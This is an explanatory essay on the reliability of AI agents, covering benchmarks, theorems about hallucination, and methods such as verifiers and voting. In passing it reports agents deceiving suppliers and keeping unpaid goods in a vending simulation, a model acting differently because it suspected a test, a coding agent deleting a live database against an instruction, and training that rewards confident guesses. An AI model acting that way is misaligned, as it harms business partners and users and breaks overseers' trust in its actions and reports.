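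DeepSeek V3 met this condition in 19% of its attempts at the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while most of the weaker models never did. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox because those two models also earned the most credit on these tasks. They suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation is that the measure often flags productive work, such as when an agent searches the web, opens a page, runs a program and writes a file. An agent stuck on one tool has an H of zero, so the measure would miss this familiar kind of breakdown. The 19% is best read as a rate of unusually varied tool use, some of which was probably confused.

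GLM-4.5 Air failed to finish even the first subtask in 1% of attempts at the shortest tasks and 25% of attempts at the longest. The study didn't test models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which are likely to be more reliable.

### When a request arrives in pieces

People often leave out details when they first ask for something and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on this. It split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long it will take him to have 60. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers one message too early will give three hours instead of the correct five.

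Across six kinds of task, the models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces. Performance dropped even in conversations with two messages. The test was also generous, because a model could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was right.

The models' best results on each task fell only a little. The gap between their best and worst results on the same task grew much more, so most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues trace the loss to models writing very long replies, offering full solutions too soon, guessing at missing details, and then relying too much on their own earlier answers. This overreliance resembles self-conditioning, although here the mistake often begins as a reasonable guess.

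In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, rather than to unreliability in the models themselves. The two accounts are largely compatible, since a model that guesses a missing detail has often misjudged what the user wants. In May 2026, Chen, Wu and Leskovec reported in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still did worse over several messages, although extra training nearly closed the gap in small models.

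These were conversations with a simulated user, so they are indirect evidence about agents. An agent also has more to undo, because it may have acted on a wrong guess many times before it gets the missing detail.

### When agents work together

Groups of agents can fail in ways that a single agent can't, but many of their failures would also occur with a single agent. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined systems that used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 for coding, mathematics and general tasks. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and failure to check the result.

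A high figure for misalignment between agents is not enough to show that splitting the work between them caused the failures, because the category includes errors that a lone agent can make. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* used the same scheme and placed 32.3% of its failures in this category. Actions that contradicted the agent's own reasoning made up 13.2%, drifting away from the task 7.4%, and failing to ask for clarification 6.8%, all of which can happen with a single agent. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input, which clearly need a second agent, together made up only 2.7%.

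When agents lead one another into error, the problem may be too much agreement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents worked together to estimate a probability. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident figure because none of them checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In the third, the agents settled on a middle value. Three cases can't show how often this happens, but they show why a second agent doesn't necessarily add an independent opinion.

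### A year of running a vending machine

The company Andon Labs tests agents by having them run businesses, some simulated and some real. In its original simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent ran a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task was simple, but every model failed badly in some runs. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and then rarely recovered. The failures had no clear link to when the model's context filled up, so running out of room for information can't be the whole explanation.

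Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. The agent starts with $500, and its score is the money it has after one simulated year. Some suppliers cheat, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave these average scores on 24 September.

| Model | Average money at the end | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
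| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

All of these agents finished with many times the money they started with, so on average they kept the business going for a year. According to the *Vending-Bench 2* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. People who actually tried the simulation might make much less than the estimate.

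The money an agent makes is only a rough measure of whether it keeps track of its work. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real business that treated suppliers this way would soon have trouble finding new ones.

A model can also do badly because it suspects it is being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year. It recalled details from the paper about the benchmark and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Fable was right that it was in a test, and partly right about the traps, so its low score is weak evidence of how it would run a real machine.

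Agents have not done well at running real businesses so far. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent their own businesses and try to sell to real customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, losing an average of $89 per business, but it made no sales. Few people could make a new business profitable in 77 hours either, so the result mainly shows that these agents didn't find an easy way to make money.

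### Three incidents

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, in a case that Rabanser and colleagues cite. The model mistakenly ran a destructive command, violating a clear instruction. The instruction was only text in the model's context and couldn't block the command, which succeeded because the agent had permission to change the live data. If the agent had been able to change only a test copy, the same error would have destroyed only test data.

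In another case, bad judgement caused the damage. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers agents that ran real vending machines. One of them offered customers credits for its "happy hour" price, which amounted to borrowing money from them on terrible terms. No tool failed and nobody had forbidden the offer. Tighter access rights would not have helped much, since a shop agent needs to set prices and make offers. Requiring a person to approve any new kind of promotion would probably have caught it. According to the report, none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

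An AI agent running a vending machine in a newspaper's offices failed under deliberate pressure. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that reporters from The Wall Street Journal had "systematically manipulated" the agent into giving away its stock. The model let customers talk it into terrible deals, and it also had no limit on what it could buy or give away without approval. A second agent acting as chief executive didn't prevent the losses, which is a reason not to count one model's supervision of another as a firm limit.

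An agent's safeguards are easier to judge than its model. Nobody can say how often Replit's agent would have repeated its mistake, but it could not have deleted the live database if the system had denied it permission to do so.

### Can one step take the blame?

Suppose the receipts agent records £18 as £78 at step 12. At step 30 it finds that the month's total is £60 too high, ignores the difference, and submits a wrong report. Either correcting the misreading or investigating the £60 difference would have prevented this, so someone asked to label a single step as the cause of the failure could reasonably choose either one.

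Experts agree fairly well, but far from perfectly, on the source of a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators first worked separately to find the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it began. On a scale similar to kappa, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), all three annotators chose exactly the same point in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%.

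Discussion can raise agreement between annotators without making their labels more accurate. In Cemri and colleagues' study, kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.88 as annotators refined their shared definitions. Refining definitions together is a good way to make labels consistent, but another group could settle on different definitions and agree just as well. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts had to attribute each failure to a single agent and a single step. They discussed uncertain cases until they agreed, so the finished dataset gives one answer even for those cases.

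Language models judge failures less reliably when they see only the result. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three other models the final response from a group of agents along with the correct answer, and the three models disagreed about what kind of failure had occurred. It also notes that faulty runs often finish without an error message. A judge therefore needs the full trajectory, and even then it may have to choose between several causes. For this reason, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have more than one label.

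A developer can test whether a step caused a failure by correcting it and running the agent again from that point. If the new run succeeds, the step may have been the cause, but the agent might also have succeeded on a second try without the correction, as agents in ShellBench sometimes did. To tell the difference, the developer needs to compare success rates over many runs with and without the correction.

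## Are these failures unavoidable in language models?

Some of the failures described so far have obvious remedies, such as tighter permissions. But several papers argue that others are mathematically unavoidable, however large the models become. These papers mostly discuss "hallucinations", which usually means plausible false statements, though some papers count any wrong answer. The central theorems are sound, but they show much less about everyday work than the papers' conclusions suggest.

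### A limit on computation per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, start from how much computing a model does. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To choose its next token, a model does an amount of computation that depends on the length of its input and not on the difficulty of the question. For N tokens, each represented by d numbers, it does roughly N² × d operations.
2. Some tasks take more operations than that.
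3. Nobody can correctly complete a task in fewer steps than it requires, so the model must fail at these tasks or succeed by luck.
4. Checking an answer can take as much work as finding it, so a second agent can't reliably check the first.

To illustrate the first step, Sikka and Sikka report that a small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an equation. The second step relies on a 1965 theorem that computers given more time can solve some problems they can't solve in less. They conclude that a model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" on any task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is less than N.

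The main flaw is that the limit applies to one token, and a model can write thousands. Someone who can only add two digits at a time can still add up a long column by writing down each intermediate result. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey how written reasoning affects which problems can be solved by transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. Without written reasoning, transformers can solve only problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. With enough of it, idealised transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. That includes multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), one of Sikka and Sikka's examples of an impossible task. These results show what a transformer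 could do with the right internal settings, but not that training will find them.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, though they call this an intuition. They argue that each reasoning step has the same limit, but this doesn't matter if the task can be split into small enough steps. They also argue that models can't write enough tokens for many tasks. This is true of some tasks, such as listing every string of 100 zeros and ones, but no computer could finish that list either.

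The argument also fails for many tasks of ordinary size. If n is less than N and no greater than d, which is usually in the thousands, then n³ is less than N² × d. By Sikka and Sikka's measure, the operations the model does on a single token are then enough for the task.

### Is checking as hard as doing?

Checking an answer can take far less computation than producing it, so the claim about checking does not hold in general. Suppose an agent reports that matrix C is the product of matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that takes about three million. It picks a random list x of zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx. If C is wrong, the check misses the error at most half the time, so ten checks, each with a new random list, would all miss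 it less than once in 1,000 cases.

Sikka and Sikka's other example is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. They calculate that, without shortcuts, confirming the shortest route through 20 cities means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. A method from 1962 takes about 420 million steps (20² × 2²⁰), which a laptop can do in seconds. With hundreds of cities, the worst cases are hard for every known method, with or without a language model. But a delivery firm may only need a route that gets the van back by five o'clock, and a program can check that by adding up the driving times.

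An agent can run programs like these, so the limit on its model doesn't apply to the whole system. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that several models together, or a model combined with other software, can do more, and so they concede most of the argument as it applies to agents.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a firmer limit on models alone in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. No single transformer that stores numbers to a fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even with written reasoning, because it eventually loses track of positions in a very long input. The more hopeful results in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey let the precision grow with the input. But a fixed-precision transformer can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can if it works in a loop with outside memory and simple tools for reading and replacing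 text.

Qiao and colleagues also tested three models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. At each step, the agent version chose one operation and worked out the result, and a tool that did no arithmetic wrote it into the expression. On expressions with 30 operations, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same models answering in a single reply. On short expressions, the agents sometimes did worse, because every extra step was another chance to make a mistake. The loop therefore removes a limit on what a model can compute, but not the risk of a mistake at each step, which is the basis of LeCun's argument about compounding errors.

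### Questions that no program can always answer

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses results from computability theory, which studies what programs can do with unlimited time. Its first theorem uses a technique called diagonalisation. All the models and all the questions are numbered, and the correct answer to each question is defined as the opposite of the output of the model with the same number.

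| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| "Correct" answer | No | Yes | No |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. Tools don't help, because an agent with software tools is also a program and can go on the list. The same argument applies to every other program, so the theorem doesn't show a weakness specific to language models. It also provides no evidence about questions people ask, because the proof defines its correct answers only to differ from the models' answers.

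Another of their theorems concerns the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this in every case, so any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only 50, someone could add a table with the 50 correct answers, and the result would be the program that Turing proved impossible.

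Turing's result rules out a method that can judge termination for all programs, but many individual loops are easy to judge. An agent can also run the program with a time limit, or answer that it doesn't know. Mohsin and colleagues therefore go too far when they apply the result to practical questions such as "Will this loop terminate?"

### How "infinitely many" can still be rare

The weakest step in these arguments is the one from "some errors must exist" to "errors must be common." Suppose an agent fails on every request longer than a million words and on no others. It fails on infinitely many possible requests, but if only one in a billion of the requests it receives is that long, its failure rate is one in a billion.

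Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove this formally. They first show that for some set of correct answers, every language model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. (Mohsin and colleagues claim much the same, but their printed proof mistakenly tests each model on only one question.) Suzuki and colleagues then prove that suitable training can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as desired, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the inputs will be. They don't show that existing models have enough data, so their theorem isn't evidence that errors are rare today. It does show that computability theory can't explain why an agent misreads a receipt. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), which made the computability argument well known, acknowledges that the argument doesn't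 account for errors on problems within a model's abilities.

The statistical argument in Mohsin and colleagues' paper is more relevant to ordinary questions. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts and must have seen each one. Their formula for how many training examples this takes is doubtful, because they derive it from a bound on how many are sufficient, not how many are necessary. The basic point holds, but it is a limit on memory. The receipts agent didn't learn March's receipts in training, but it doesn't need to remember them because it can open the files.

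### Training that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful explanation, in two parts. The first concerns base models, which have completed only the initial stage of training, where they learn to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This assumes that the model's probabilities match how often things occur in the text, which this training encourages.

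Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because later training can change the behavior that produces them. They describe a simple machine that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise answers "I don't know". It would be little use for most work, but it shows that a system can avoid false statements without having every answer.

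The second part explains why models still guess after later training. Suppose the receipts agent is 60% sure that a blurred total is £18. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, guessing scores 0.6 points on average and "unreadable" scores zero. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so admitting doubt is better. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

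This affects which models look best. OpenAI's web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, with 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest.

Scoring by accuracy alone also discourages developers from fixing the problem. In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the researchers had four models answer each question twice and decline to answer if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this improvement.

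Even with a penalty of three or nine points for wrong answers stated in the question, all four models scored below zero without the double check. They would have scored higher by declining every question. To decline at the right times, a model also has to identify when it is likely to be wrong, which the Princeton study found agents often can't do.

This is good evidence that common tests reward guessing. It doesn't show how much of models' guessing the tests cause, because the researchers didn't train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare them. The explanation fits the audio-clip training task, which gave full reward to a false report.

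### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

None of these arguments depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT, a type of logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Aaronson (2026) reported that in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with a method whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n).

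Sikka and Sikka rely on the proved theorem from 1965. Mohsin and colleagues' theorems on hallucination use diagonalisation, the halting problem and counting, while Kalai and colleagues' main results are statistical. Kalai and colleagues also mention questions whose answers are too hard to compute, such as what an encrypted message contains, but this example assumes only that the encryption is hard to break.

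The refutation also doesn't make hard problems easy. The hypothesis was a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP (Beame, 2024, *CSE 599I Course Notes*), so P ≠ NP may still be true. Even with a million variables, √log n is less than four, so the new method's running time still grows very quickly.

### When there is nothing to check against

The theorems don't support Vishal Sikka's broad claim about agents that "there is no way they can be reliable," which he made in a Wired article excerpted in Briefly's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up*. A stronger sceptical argument is that when an agent uses Freivalds' method to check a matrix product, the guarantee comes from the method and the program that runs it. The model may still write the check incorrectly, skip it or ignore the result. Kambhampati's group makes a similar point about plans.

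Many everyday tasks have no such program. Code can check whether a report accounts for all 50 payments, but not whether the agent chose the right definition of a duplicate. It also can't determine whether a summary is fair or a customer deserves a refund.

The sceptics are right that nobody can guarantee an agent's work on these tasks, but the error rate need not be high. The more serious problem is that without a reliable check, it is harder to train a model to do the task well and to measure whether it does.

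### Which failures are limits in principle?

Most of the failures in earlier sections come from training or engineering.

| Failure | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Being unable to answer every possible question | Limit in principle | Some problems have no method that always works |
| Lacking a fact that the agent can't look up or work out | Limit in principle | The information is missing, though the agent can say so |
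| Guessing, or reporting unfinished work as done | Largely training | Tests and rewards often favour a confident answer |
| Making more mistakes after earlier ones | Largely training | Reasoning models avoided this in the running-sum task, though not in every test |
| Invalid plans | Largely training | Newer models solve far more planning problems, though a guarantee needs an outside checker |
| Losing an instruction when the harness summarises the context | Engineering | The harness can keep instructions in a separate list |
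| Deleting a live database by mistake | Engineering, as well as a model error | Tighter permissions would block the command |
| Different results at temperature zero | Largely engineering | Rounding can depend on how the provider batches requests |

The failures that the table attributes to training may still be hard to remove. Developers may not know how to reward honest doubt without also rewarding an agent that gives up too soon.

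A single mistake can also have several causes. If a receipt is so blurred that £18 and £78 look identical, no model can read the amount from the image alone. Training determines whether the model guesses or reports the problem, and a well-designed harness would compare the model's reading with the payment in the spreadsheet.

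## What makes agents more reliable?

If the receipts agent reads £18 as £78, a line of code can catch the mistake by checking the spreadsheet for a £78 payment. The code doesn't need to read receipts to do this, because it only has to reject the wrong amount so that the model looks at the scan again.

### Checkers outside the model

Researchers call a check like this a verifier, meaning anything outside the model that accepts or rejects a step or a result. Usually, the model proposes an answer and tries again if the verifier rejects it. According to *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), most systems that pair a language model with the plan checker VAL use it this way, to filter or repair plans as the system runs.

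A good verifier also shows the model where its plan fails. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains that VAL identifies the first action in an invalid plan whose preconditions fail. In the invalid blocks plan, that would be step 5, which picks up B while A is on top of it. The mistake that caused this was at step 3, which picks up A too early, so the model still has to trace the error back to its cause.

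The value of a verifier depends on how many wrong answers it lets through. Suppose a model is right on 70% of its tries, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. If the harness keeps asking until the verifier accepts something, and the tries are independent, the accepted answer is right with probability

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 96%

With a perfect verifier, every accepted answer would be right, and the model's mistakes would only add time. But if the verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the task is so hard that the model is right on only 5% of its tries, then the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 34%. Most accepted answers are wrong because the model produces so many wrong answers for the verifier to miss.

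Software tests often have this flaw. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of the apparent successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, came from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked into the training data.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has some of the strongest verifiers. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results, so readers can trust a checked proof without trusting the model that wrote it.

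A proof checker keeps errors from compounding. The model can make any number of mistakes along the way, because none of them can get into the finished proof.

The same idea works for planning. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a model writes a program for a whole class of planning problems, along with a proof that the program is correct. A trusted verifier checks the proof, so nobody has to check each plan. The paper also describes certificates that let a separate program confirm that a problem has no solution. These would help the agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested, which rarely recognised impossible tasks.

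A verifier checks only the formal version of a problem, which may leave out something obvious. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge. Most people told that Harry read *Walden* would conclude that he gained knowledge, but a logic program returns "uncertain" if the formal version omits that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

Logic programs can also remove contradictions from a model's answers. BeliefBank, a 2021 system that Cheng and colleagues describe, stores a model's answers and uses a solver to flip those that clash with the rest. If a model accepted that magpies are birds and that birds have wings, but denied that magpies have wings, the solver would have to change at least one of the three answers. This makes the answers consistent, but the solver can't check them against the facts, so it may keep the wrong ones.

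### Very small steps with a vote

A harness can reduce errors without a verifier by asking the model for the same step several times and taking a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made every move correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning or tools.

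MAKER works like this:

1. The harness makes a new call to the model for each move. The context contains only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so it contains none of the earlier mistakes that cause self-conditioning.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The harness discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
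4. It collects more replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and then goes on to the next move. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3.

To see why this works, let p be the chance that a vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree with each other. If the right answer wins, it has k more votes than the wrong one. Switching every vote in that sequence gives a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, and this is true of every winning sequence, so these are also the overall odds that the right answer wins. Written as a probability,

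success per step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of completing s steps without an error is this probability raised to the power s. The table shows the results for p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Odds that the right answer wins a step | Chance of a million steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 970,000 to 1 | 36% |
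| 4 | About 96 million to 1 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote makes an error about 99 times less likely, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate for short replies was about one in 1,000, lower than in the table. At that rate, a three-vote lead gives a more than 99% chance of finishing.

In Apple's tests, models failed at around eight disks even when given the algorithm, but they had to write out the whole solution in one reply. MAKER's success is strong evidence that engineering can fix such failures without a better model.

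### When voting fails

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one at some step, voting makes the outcome worse. With a 40% chance that each vote is right, the right answer wins 23% of the time at k = 3 and less than 2% at k = 10. A single step like that would probably make a million-step run fail.

Meyerson and colleagues checked for this danger before the full run. They tried 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, most steps needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds. The first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the software accepted long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones. The error rate rose to about 10% for replies over roughly 700 tokens, so a long reply was a sign that the model's reasoning had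 gone wrong. Discarding these replies removed some of the shared errors.

If a receipt is too blurred to read, every vote may be for the same wrong amount. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the request between votes, which might help if the wording caused the error, but it won't make a blurred receipt readable.

The Tower of Hanoi also divides neatly into steps. A few lists of numbers describe the whole position, and the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. A programmer fixing a fault in a large project has to work out what the steps are, and the right next change may depend on code in dozens of files. Voting also requires answers that a program can match. Two good summaries of a contract will almost never use the same words, so another model would have to judge whether they mean the same thing, and it could make mistakes too.

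Larger steps are less reliable, because the more decisions a reply contains, the less likely it is to be entirely right. Under the researchers' formula, the cost of reaching a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. They also tried having models split up the task, with promising early results on multiplying long numbers. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether most valuable work can be divided this finely.

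### Can a model check its own work?

Early evidence suggested that models couldn't reliably find their own mistakes, so developers still needed outside verifiers. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models didn't reliably improve their reasoning when they reviewed it without outside evidence of whether it was right. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) cites similar findings for planning, where self-criticism could make plans worse and the gains came from a sound external verifier.

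Agents are better placed to correct their own mistakes than a chatbot reviewing its own essay, because their tools keep returning new evidence. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors in 1,259 recordings of agents using desktop programs and websites in *When to Intervene?*. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) without help, often within a few steps. In one flight search, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's page three steps later.

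In 172 of the recoveries, nothing in the recording showed the agent noticing an error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything, then choose the right product. If we leave these cases out, agents visibly noticed and fixed 39% of their errors.

The recovery rate was 55% on desktop tasks, ranging from 46% to 66% across the three models tested there, but only 33% on web tasks. Part of that gap may be because the web recordings had no screenshots, and Duan and colleagues counted a recovery only if they could see evidence of it. Both rates are much higher than the 19% that Li and Cai found for Qwen3-8B, although the two studies defined and labelled errors differently.

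Since agents fix about half of their errors unaided, interrupting them after every mistake would waste a lot of effort. Duan and colleagues built a tool that predicts, when an agent makes an error, whether it will recover. The tool scored 9% better than the best alternative. Developers could use it to intervene only when the agent is unlikely to recover, although waiting is a bad policy if the next step might delete something.

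Agents that find an error don't always fix it efficiently. *ParaRecover* (2026) tested how agents that make several tool calls at once recover after some of the calls go wrong. The agents were fairly good at locating the errors but poor at writing a new plan. For every model, more than 89% of the new plans still finished the task, so the main harm was wasted calls.

Li and Cai cite some evidence, from a 2026 benchmark called ReflecTool-Bench, that models are worse at spotting their own errors than other errors. This is a reason to have a separate agent review the work, as Anthropic did with its application builder. But the reviewer needs new evidence, such as the running application that Anthropic's evaluator tested. In planning tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, reviewers without new evidence didn't help.

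### Training agents to recover

Developers often train agents by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Agents learn very little this way on long tasks. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes a 100-step task about once in 170 attempts, and the lack of reward for the other 169 doesn't show which step went wrong. Chen and colleagues find that many researchers now score individual steps instead. They warn that the people who design these scores and the people who design the tests may share assumptions about what progress looks like, in which case the tests could miss the same faults as the training.

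Li and Cai's method, ReflectPO, gives an agent practice at recovering:

1. The agent attempts each task several times. Software then looks for places where attempts that had been identical took different paths and got different results, and for places where an attempt went round in a loop.
2. A stronger model reads that part of the record and writes a hint about what to reconsider.
3. The agent starts again from a saved copy of the environment, with the hint in its context.
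4. Training strengthens the new actions if they led to a better result than the original ones. It removes the hint first, so that the agent learns to recover without one.

With this training, Qwen3-8B's average score on two tests of tool use rose from 39.6 to 45.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning added 1.7 points, a better way of assigning credit to individual steps added 1.9, and the recovery practice added 2.1. In one task, a trained agent set a budget limit of $20,000 when the user had meant 20,000 yuan, then corrected its own mistake by changing the limit to $2,857.14.

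The share of wrong steps that the agent later repaired was only 2.5 percentage points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the agent still left most of its errors uncorrected. Li and Cai tested only two small models, and larger ones may respond differently. They also report average scores, which don't show whether the agent became more consistent from run to run.

A verifier can provide the reward during training as well as check the finished work. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* uses VAL to provide the reward, and *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trained models on VAL's feedback about each step of their reasoning. The models in the second study wrote more valid plans, but did not reach 100% validity in every domain, and the paper recommends still using a verifier after training. Fewer plans need repair after this kind of training.

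According to Cheng and colleagues, many studies have found that training on large collections of questions and answers is not enough to stop models from contradicting themselves. This makes sense because a contradiction involves at least two answers, and such training rewards each answer separately.

### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, tested whether a group of agents would catch mistakes that one agent misses. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group, using 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. In the first kind of group, the agents worked separately and the software joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a lead agent directed the rest. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a lead agent with some direct discussion. Every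 arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

The table shows how each benchmark's best and worst groups compared with a single agent. The changes are relative, so +81% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Type of work | Single agent's success | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
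| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all benchmarks and types of group, the average change was −0.3%. Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to whether the work divides into independent parts. In the financial tasks, one agent could read news about a company while another read its official filings and a third looked at its operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the wall. A group split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the first two jobs hardly needed doing, and then used up its budget on messages.

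Extra agents also tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is the best supported of the study's general findings, although office tasks were an exception, with a small gain. The statistical model behind the finding explained a little over a third of the variation in results.

Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for groups with a lead agent. These are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the records of each run, not of how many more tasks failed. Separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. Groups with a lead agent failed on 53.7%, almost the same as single agents.

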